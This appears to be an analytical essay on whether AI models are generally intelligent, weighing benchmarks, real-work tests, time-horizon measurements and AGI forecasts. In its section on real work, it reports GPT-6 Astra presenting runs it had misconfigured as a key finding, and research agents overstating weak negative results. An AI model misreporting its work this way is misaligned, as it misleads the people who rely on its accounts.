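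Running a question-answering model in a loop can turn it into an agent. Suppose an oracle can answer any question accurately, and a shopkeeper who is losing customers asks it what to do. The shopkeeper follows the advice, reports that it failed and asks again. The oracle takes that failure into account in its second answer. The oracle can also answer "What should I be trying to achieve?", so it can propose goals as well as plans. But it lacks initiative, since nothing happens until the shopkeeper asks.

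So oracles, like agents, can adapt to feedback, at least when someone relays it to them. Models already do this, within limits, in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Oracles and agents differ in initiative, but it is much less clear whether initiative is part of general intelligence. We would not usually say that a brilliant adviser who never starts a project has a narrower intellect than one who does.

The Delphi comparison also has a weakness. It is appealing because the oracle is accurate about everything, but current models are not. The comparison shows that a lack of initiative would not disqualify such an oracle from being generally intelligent, but it cannot show that GPT-6 Astra or any other model is that accurate. Chen and colleagues depend on premise 2 to show that.

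### The reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

The best-known reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, disputes the premise that performance on benchmarks, even many of them, is sufficient evidence of general intelligence. It expands a short response that they published in *Nature*. Some of its claims are conceptual and would hold however good the models became, but some of its factual claims are already out of date.

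Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They think Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by substituting an easier standard. This is partly true, though researchers never agreed on a single definition. Legg and Hutter's formula also doesn't specify where goals come from, so it doesn't support requiring a system to choose its own.

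Another argument is that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason abstractly. In a recent study, language models often agreed with human evaluators about how reliable a news source was, but gave confident verdicts where people withheld judgement because there was too little evidence.

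Both examples support the claim that one kind of success is not enough, but they do not show that behaviour is a poor guide. We deny that pigeons have general intelligence largely because of how they behave in other situations, and the researchers detected the models' overconfidence by looking at more of their answers. Both judgements draw on a wider range of behaviour, which Chen and colleagues say they rely on when they write that no single test is definitive.

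Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that language models "struggle with long-horizon reasoning" and need people to set up, evaluate and correct their work. The first claim now needs qualifying. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR (November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The tasks have checkable answers and are mostly in software, and a model completes tasks of that length only half the time. Models therefore still fail often on long tasks, but it would be misleading to say that they can't do day-long work.

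Models had solved some of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that some of these were obscure rather than deep, and that the solutions mostly recombined known techniques, which was a reasonable claim at the time. A research paper quoted on Leiter Reports was just as cautious, stating that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems in it and that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one of them.

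The point about obscurity no longer holds, because by late 2026 AI systems had proved major results on problems that leading mathematicians had worked on for decades, including the Navier–Stokes problem. The point about recombination could still hold, since a proof can be important even if it is assembled from known parts. But much of human mathematics is assembled the same way, so a standard that disqualifies a model for recombination would also disqualify most mathematicians.

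The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite 2023 analyses of how many workplace tasks AI could do, and the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The analyses concern models that are long out of date, and the estimate depends on how businesses adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. It is also odd to use such figures in a paper that objects to defining AGI in economic rather than cognitive terms.

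Their claim that models remain brittle has better support. They cite experiments in which Gu and colleagues removed or swapped medical images and found this brittleness, though only in models from 2025.

### Does it matter how much a skill cost to learn?

Children learn to talk from far less language than a model needs. Chen and colleagues reply that efficiency is not the same as intelligence, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks they underestimate how large the gap is. She thinks it shows that a baby recognises a pattern, while a model relies on sheer quantity of data.

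The chess comparison works as long as the game stays the same. Suppose instead that the rules change every five years and both players have to start again. The fast learner plays at master level for four years out of every five, while the slow learner, who needs ten years, never reaches that level. In a match under old, familiar rules, they would play equally well, and they would score the same on a benchmark.

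How efficiently a system learns matters much more if general intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar tasks, as Chollet's definition requires, than if it means already having a wide range of skills. Chen and colleagues can dismiss efficiency only by favouring the second meaning.

How much data it took to train a model is a separate question, though, from how much the trained model needs in order to learn something new. A model may have been trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes and still learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, as Astra did. Unlike the slow chess player in the example, who is slow every time, a model may learn slowly in training and quickly afterwards.

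That weakens the objection based on the comparison with children, but learning quickly within a session is of limited use if the model cannot keep what it learned. David Duffy, replying to Freschi, compares models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe trouble forming new memories, and says that such patients can still be generally intelligent. This is a fair point about intelligence at a given moment, but an employer who had to explain the job again every morning would probably still see a gap in the worker's abilities.

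A contributor to Leiter Reports would also count energy and computing resources when judging intelligence. He compares a language model to a projectile from a huge cannon, which can match a bird's speed without achieving flight. The comparison assumes that the model's method works only on the tasks it was designed for. If the cannon could send its projectile anywhere a bird can go, including places nobody had planned for, the objection would be about resource use, which can fall without changing what a system can do.

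### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are factual, and researchers can test whether models handle tasks unlike those in their training data, stay on track through long projects, recognize when the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion, and retain what they learn. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter raises another factual question on his blog. He says law professors have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges, and suggests this is because judges often have reasons they do not write down. If he is right, models trained on written decisions lack part of a judge's competence, and researchers should be able to detect the gap by comparing the models' decisions with those of real courts.

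Some disagreements are about the meaning of "general". If it means broad and deep competence, a system that only answers questions can be generally intelligent, and the remaining question is how good its answers are. If it includes starting projects unprompted, no oracle qualifies, even one that never makes a mistake. The starting definition of "almost all cognitive tasks" doesn't settle which meaning is right, because people can reasonably disagree about whether choosing a goal is a task. The blog post *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and concludes that the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

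Maudlin disagrees about what the word "intelligence" means. He could accept that a model does everything a person does and still deny that it is intelligent, because he thinks the word refers partly to how people do it. Better benchmark scores would not change his mind, though a discovery about how models or brains work might.

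## The gap between test scores and finished work

One factual question in that dispute is whether models can stay on track through long projects, and the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that, according to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes the announcement of a proof via Anthropic's Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and leaves discussion of it to a later post.

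That same month, Epoch AI gave tasks from its own daily work to six leading models, including the two at the top of its benchmark index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### Proofs as evidence of ability

A new proof of an open problem is better evidence of mathematical ability than any exam result, because two of the main objections to benchmark scores do not apply to it. The model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody had, and it cannot have used a shortcut, because a proof checker accepts an argument only if every step follows.

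Credit for Navier–Stokes is disputed, however. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents deserve less credit for the idea, but they still had to turn it into a complete proof.

Failed attempts also matter relatively little in mathematics. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours do 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century. Most of that work could fail, as long as a computer could recognise the argument that succeeded. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. With a checker and ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Without a checker, someone has to pick one of the ten answers, and if they can't tell good from bad, the chance of picking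 a correct answer is still 30%. A client who orders a market report usually has no such checker.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI had run a first version of its test in October. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked each result against a list of what they would expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision.

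Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's house style, while a human designer made a simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

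In November, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to check its own work would not have solved the problem.

How can a model meet 82% of the requirements and fail every task? A task counts as automated only if the model meets all of them. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others, then:

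- at 65% per requirement, it completes 0.65¹⁰ = 1.3% of tasks
- at 82%, it completes 0.82¹⁰ = 14%
- at 93%, it completes 0.93¹⁰ = 48%

Real requirements are not independent or equally hard, so these numbers are not estimates for Epoch AI's tasks. But they show why the share of tasks finished can be far below partial scores and then catch up quickly.

Epoch AI's index rates the two leading models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, about equally, so it did not predict the 17-point difference in their work. With so few tasks, luck could account for part of that difference.

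The standard set by Epoch AI's staff is also high, because the organisation hires specialists and its graders have firm preferences. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The study is therefore good evidence that models could not yet replace Epoch AI's staff, but weaker evidence about how they compare with the average office worker.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 real projects span 23 freelance fields and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

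When the index came out in 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard, or six out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer figures of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 completed about 38 projects and failed about 202. Chance cannot explain the rise, since the standard error of a 15.8% rate on 240 projects is only 2.4 points. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so 15.8% may already be out of date.

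The rate counts every project equally, whatever its size. Scale AI, which helped to create the index, reports that the median project takes about 11.5 hours and costs $200. The averages are at least 25 hours and $583, so a few large projects make up much of the total. If agents succeed mainly on the smaller projects, the share of work they complete, measured by value, could be well below 15.8%.

Other features of the index make agents look worse. Many projects involve 3D models, architecture, video or audio, where an agent may fail because it cannot see or hear its own work well. A second professional would probably not match the first every time, so humans would also score below 100% on this measure.

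GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many occupations, gives a very different result. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts soon after GDPval appeared, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they note that the tasks in both are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. The tasks begin after someone has found the client, worked out what the client wants and written the brief.

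### Research without an answer key

Research is a harder case, since part of the job is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two research teams with papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and web access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The research teams then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

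The agents did all of the engineering without help, but their two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. The agents proposed much the same hypotheses as the original researchers, then rejected them based on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They left more than half of their model budget unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it.

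These agents had AI reviewers read their drafts, and over dozens of rounds the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and could not replace a bad research design with a better one.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness reproduced nearly all the failures, so the choice of model or software does not seem to be the main cause. More importantly, most people could not write a NeurIPS paper in six days either. The result is evidence against claims that AI can take over research, but it is weak evidence about whether a model is as capable as an ordinary adult.

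Agents also seem to find it hard to invent new methods. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents without internet access look for faster ways to train a small model, and found that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The ingredients of the best results all resembled ones already in the literature.

Models are also weak at judging research proposals. Anthropic's TASTE test has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time at its highest effort setting, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, each score has a standard error of about five points, so even the best score is only two standard errors above guessing. TASTE also measures agreement with researchers, and a model could disagree with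 them and be right.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR has found rapid progress on much longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its measure, the time horizon. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had models attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which one can write as:

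probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

- t is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t = h, the formula gives 1/2.
- b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

A horizon of 27 hours therefore refers to human working time, not to how long the model runs.

The 27-hour figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise in a year. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them. The models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

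The exact length of a horizon is much less certain than the trend. Before the update, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's tasks were nearly saturated at the time. Saturation also made the results more sensitive to technical choices. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

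*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much uncertainty about how long tasks take humans matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

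Doubling an AI's time horizon is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Recent progress took place in the harder range, which makes it more impressive.

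METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

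### Reliability over long chains of steps

A small chance of error at each step can ruin a long task. If every step has to go right and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

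Each tenfold cut in the error rate allows a task ten times as long at the same level of success.

The same reasoning connects time horizons at different success rates. If a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task (in human working time), its success rate halves with every additional h:

probability of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Setting the probability to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, t = h × log 0.8/log 0.5 = 0.322h. A 12-hour horizon at 50% success, like Cotra's figure for Opus 4.6, would correspond to 3.9 hours at 80%. A 27-hour horizon would correspond to 8.7 hours at 80%, and at 99% the model could handle only tasks of up to about 23 minutes. An employer who needs 99% reliability and a researcher who reports 50% horizons can therefore have very different but accurate impressions of the same model.

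METR's measurements show an even larger drop in task length than a constant failure rate implies. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's results for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. With a constant failure rate, the 80% figure would be 44 minutes. For the earlier model o3, it would be 30 minutes, but METR measured 20.

An 80% horizon below the prediction means that the model fails at short tasks more often than you would expect from its record on long ones, probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. If GPT-5 could never do a tenth of the tasks, however short, and failed at a constant rate on the rest, its 80% horizon would be 27 minutes, close to the measured 25. Other mixtures of easy and hard tasks would also fit. An 80% horizon above the prediction would have suggested that the model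 works reliably up to some length and then breaks down, for example because it loses track of its notes.

An employer cannot make a model reliable just by splitting work into shorter tasks. This reduces errors that build up over time, but it doesn't help with tasks the model cannot do, however short they are.

The number of steps in a task also cannot explain the whole gap, because models have completed several major proofs, which can take thousands of steps. The arithmetic above assumes that one error ruins the task, but a proof checker reports the error and the model can try again. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten, its effective success rate is 99.9% per step, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Success therefore depends on how many errors remain uncorrected, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had trouble catching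 and repairing theirs.

### Vague goals and learning on the job

Checkable answers help in training as well as in use. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed. Newsroom America explains that this has worked well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as when choosing a research direction. This explanation fits the pattern in most of these studies. But METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the difference between the two kinds of task may be less sharp than the explanation suggests.

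Vague goals are a related difficulty. Exam questions and theorems specify what the solver has to produce, but a request like "make a chart in our style" leaves most of the requirements unstated. Fable 5.1 had to infer from examples that Epoch AI values simplicity, and it failed to do so. A more reliable model would not necessarily do better, since it could carry out every step correctly and still deliver something the client did not want.

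People deal with vague goals partly by learning on the job, but a model normally keeps nothing between sessions except saved notes. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of learning from experience based on a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. A model plays eight practice games and then two scored games. Models at the time did not improve with practice.

Epoch AI has since reported that the leading models, from GPT-6 Astra onwards, score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best players. But a high score does not show that the practice games helped, because a stronger model may play better from the start. Measuring learning requires comparing a model's later games with its earlier ones.

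### A lag that closes or a difference in kind

Most of these measurements have improved quickly, which suggests that models are behind people at finished work but catching up. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. Fable's score on Epoch AI's tasks rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, if the two runs are comparable. Epoch AI also had to drop a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that work. Reliability has also improved. According to a comment on LessWrong's *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the 80% horizons have historically risen in step with the 50% ones.

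Evidence from a much larger set of tasks also supports this view. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations and found mostly gradual improvement at nearly everything, rather than sudden mastery of small groups of tasks. If some kinds of work were permanently out of AI's reach, newer models should do no better at them than older ones. However, the study included only text-based tasks that language models can attempt, so it might have missed such work.

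The case for a difference in kind depends on judgement. The best model on TASTE scored only ten points above guessing, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. These results are the clearest signs that models' judgement is well behind their other abilities. But TASTE is small and noisy, and METR has only just introduced its design task, so neither can yet show whether judgement is improving.

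The remaining weaknesses are also changing. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. Mollick still finds areas within many kinds of task where it falls well behind people, but he says these weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Even if a later model closes those gaps, it may meet his definition without being able to do most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

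The evidence so far fits a lag better than a permanent barrier, at least for work that someone can specify and check. For open-ended work, researchers need to repeat the same tests on newer models. Kirgis and colleagues designed their test to be repeated with any unpublished paper whose authors are willing to take part. They plan to use more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Clear improvement in the authors' grades would be hard to reconcile with a difference in kind. If the grades stayed at 1 or 2 out of 6 while time horizons kept doubling, the case for a difference in kind would be much stronger.

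## How forecasters have put the gap into numbers

Anyone who predicts when AI will close the gap between tests and work must first decide what would count as closing it. Forecasting sites do this with resolution criteria, which are written conditions for when a question counts as answered. Strangers must be able to agree on the outcome years later, so question writers tend to choose tests that somebody can run and score. As a result, many forecasts of general intelligence are forecasts of results on a few benchmarks.

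### Four tasks for one system

The best-known list is on Metaculus, an online platform where volunteers forecast events and the site combines their answers. The question dates from January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, defined weakly general AI as a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award in a contest for chatbots
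- get at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd sentences
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

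A Winograd sentence contains a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase.

The system must also be "unified", which rules out four specialised programs in one package. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game.

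Each condition is a proxy for a broader ability: conversation, common sense, mathematical reasoning or learning by acting. The list leaves out most of what separated models from employees in Epoch AI's tests, such as using judgement, handling vague instructions and working on projects that last for days.

### Why the question was still open

*Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, February 2026) relayed a post in which Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. The question was still open eight months later.

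One reason is that Mollick's count combines three different models, but the question requires a single system. Current models could probably do all three tasks, but somebody has to show one system doing them all.

The conditions are also stricter than their short names suggest. GPT-4.5 passed its Turing test in five-minute games of mostly small talk. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A determined judge could ask for something the developer's rules forbid and recognise the machine by its refusal. The SAT condition is hard to verify because outsiders usually can't confirm that a model has seen fewer than ten SAT exams.

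That leaves *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores an underground maze full of traps. Points are rare, so a program that learns from rewards gets little guidance. A trader on the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" because of this game and the "unified system" rule. When that market opened, Metaculus's median forecast for weakly general AI was October 18, 2025.

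GPT-6 Astra worked out dozens of unpublished games in ARC-AGI-3, so it might well manage the Atari game too. But unlike the ARC games, the Atari game doesn't wait for the player's next move. Developers have little to gain from testing a flagship model on a game from the 1980s, so the resolution date depends partly on whether anyone runs the test and announces the result.

### Whether four unrelated tasks add up to generality

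Critics of the question say that most of the conditions are narrow tasks, and that success at them is no evidence of how a system would do on a fifth task. A company could take a language model and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and the game. The result would be a single network with no separate "Montezuma part", so it would count as unified. It might be worse than the original model at everything else.

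Defenders reply that the variety of tasks matters, because a single system that can hold a conversation, solve mathematics problems and learn a video game can very likely do much else. They add that nobody seems to have built the specially trained system, although it looks feasible.

The critics are right that the wording doesn't forbid training for the four tasks. But the language models in Mollick's count were general-purpose products. They could handle Winograd sentences and SAT problems as a by-product of broader training, and they could do a great deal else, so it was sound to infer some generality from their success on the tasks. That inference would fail for a system trained specifically to settle the question, yet the same resolution criteria apply to both kinds of system.

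This dispute also affects the forecasts. If some forecasters expect a purpose-built system to count and others don't, the median forecast combines answers to two different questions.

### The harder list and the shrinking gap

A second Metaculus question is about "general AI" rather than "weakly general AI". To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that can include images and audio, use a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, score highly in every subject of MMLU, and score 90% on a set of interview-level programming problems.

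The question describes all of this as easy for a typical college-educated person. The researcher Andy Matuschak thinks it sounds more like a weak superintelligence. He has a point about the exams, since hardly anyone knows law, medicine and physics well enough to do well in every subject of MMLU. Assembling the model car takes a person only patience and dexterity, but a system that could do all office work would still fail if it could not control a robot.

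| Metaculus median | Late October 2025 | October 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | October 17, 2027 | September 3, 2027 |
| General AI | June 2033 | November 8, 2030 |
| Gap | 5.7 years | 3.2 years |

The gap shrank almost entirely because the forecast date for general AI moved 31 months earlier. The forecast date for weakly general AI moved by only six weeks in a year. That is hardly a change, since in late October 2025 the forecast moved by almost three weeks within days, from September 27 to October 17.

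The 3.2-year gap is an imperfect measure of the distance from narrow success to generality. The two-hour Turing test and the robot, rather than the exams, probably delay general AI in these forecasts, because leading models passed 90% on MMLU before Humanity's Last Exam existed. The forecast for the robot is largely a forecast about robotics.

On October 26, 2026, forecasters collectively gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived before September 23, 2026, even though that date had already passed. Some may have thought that a qualifying system existed but nobody had confirmed it yet. Others had probably not updated their answers.

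The people answering also change, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that this alone can move a combined forecast. It therefore follows individuals with good forecasting records. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for example, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which makes it more plausible that the shift on Metaculus reflects real changes of mind.

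### From weak AGI to an oracle or a superintelligence

Two more Metaculus questions measure time from the appearance of the first weakly general AI. Barnett (2020), in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how long it will then take to develop a superintelligent oracle, which would only answer questions. casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked the same about a superintelligent AI, with no such restriction in the title. In late October 2025, the median forecasts were 22.4 months for the oracle and 32.8 months for the superintelligent AI.

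It is tempting to subtract one from the other and conclude that forecasters expect the step from answering to acting to take ten months. But 240 people answered the first question and 332 the second, and their answers do not fit together:

| Months after weak AGI (October 2025) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent oracle | 5.0 | 22.4 | 159 |
| Superintelligent AI | 9.5 | 32.8 | 135 |

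The forecasts for the first superintelligent AI and the first superintelligent oracle are inconsistent whether or not such an oracle counts as a superintelligent AI. If it does, the first superintelligent AI cannot arrive later than the first oracle, but the median forecast for superintelligent AI is later. If a superintelligent AI has to do more than an oracle, it could presumably answer questions too, so the oracle should never arrive later, but the upper quartile of the oracle forecasts is later.

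The oracle forecast is also unstable. In March 2025, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) had a median of 19.1 months and an upper quartile of 98 months, with a 14.6% chance of more than 30 years. By October the upper quartile had risen to 159 months, although only seven more people had taken part.

By October 2026, the median for superintelligent AI had fallen to 28.1 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. That order is conceivable, since a superintelligence might still be unable to build a model car, but the sum is not a real forecast. Different people gave the two answers, and adding two medians does not generally give the median of the total.

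### Benchmarks and gaps

A more explicit method is to list the abilities a benchmark leaves out and estimate how long AI will take to gain each one. This was one of two methods behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses the method to estimate when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. With 5% of its computing power, an AI company could run 30 copies of this system for each of its research engineers, and each copy would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch made their own estimates using the same framework.

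The first step is to estimate when AI will saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of realistic AI research tasks with automatic scoring. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI result at the time was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person could average in eight hours. This is a fixed target, unlike saturation in the strict sense. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

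Forecasters have predicted this kind of step reasonably well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 88% for the best SWE-bench Verified score in 2025. The actual best score was 81%, up from 72% when the forecasters answered.

**Step 2: estimate each gap.** The forecasters gave every missing ability a length in months, assuming that AI kept progressing at its 2024 pace. These are their medians:

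| What RE-Bench leaves out | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
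| **Total** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The first row has the best data because it extends METR's time horizons. In the middle of Lifland's ranges, a system that saturates RE-Bench can do tasks of about 2.7 hours with 80% reliability, and the milestone requires about 89 hours, which is 33 times longer, or about five doublings. At three months per doubling, the gap is 15 months, close to the 18 that the full simulation gave.

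The other rows involve much more guesswork. Lifland estimated the gap for missing feedback by multiplying three rough ranges: how much a model's RE-Bench score depends on repeated scored attempts, how small a part of the problem that is, and how much of the problem earlier progress would already have solved. OpenAI's o3-mini turned these into a range of 0.8 to 45 months, which he kept because it seemed about right.

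FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, and the largest part of the difference, about 12 months, comes from that row. FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland on the first row. The forecasters therefore disagreed most about work that no program can check. Models were weak at this kind of work in the tests of late 2026, which somewhat supports FutureSearch's larger figure.

**Step 3: convert to calendar time.** AI that helps with AI research should shorten the later gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better software and half from more computing power, and that AI would speed up only the software half. In their example, the speed-up m grows from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at the end. If s is the fraction of the gaps already crossed, a simplified version of the calculation is:

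calendar months = 42.5 × ∫₀¹ ds / (½ + ½ m(s)), with m(s) = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^s

The estimated gap between saturating RE-Bench and reaching a superhuman coder is about 22 months, so if AI saturated RE-Bench at the end of 2026, the superhuman coder would arrive in late 2028. The full simulation also allowed for slower growth in computing power and for unreleased models. Its median arrival date was December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

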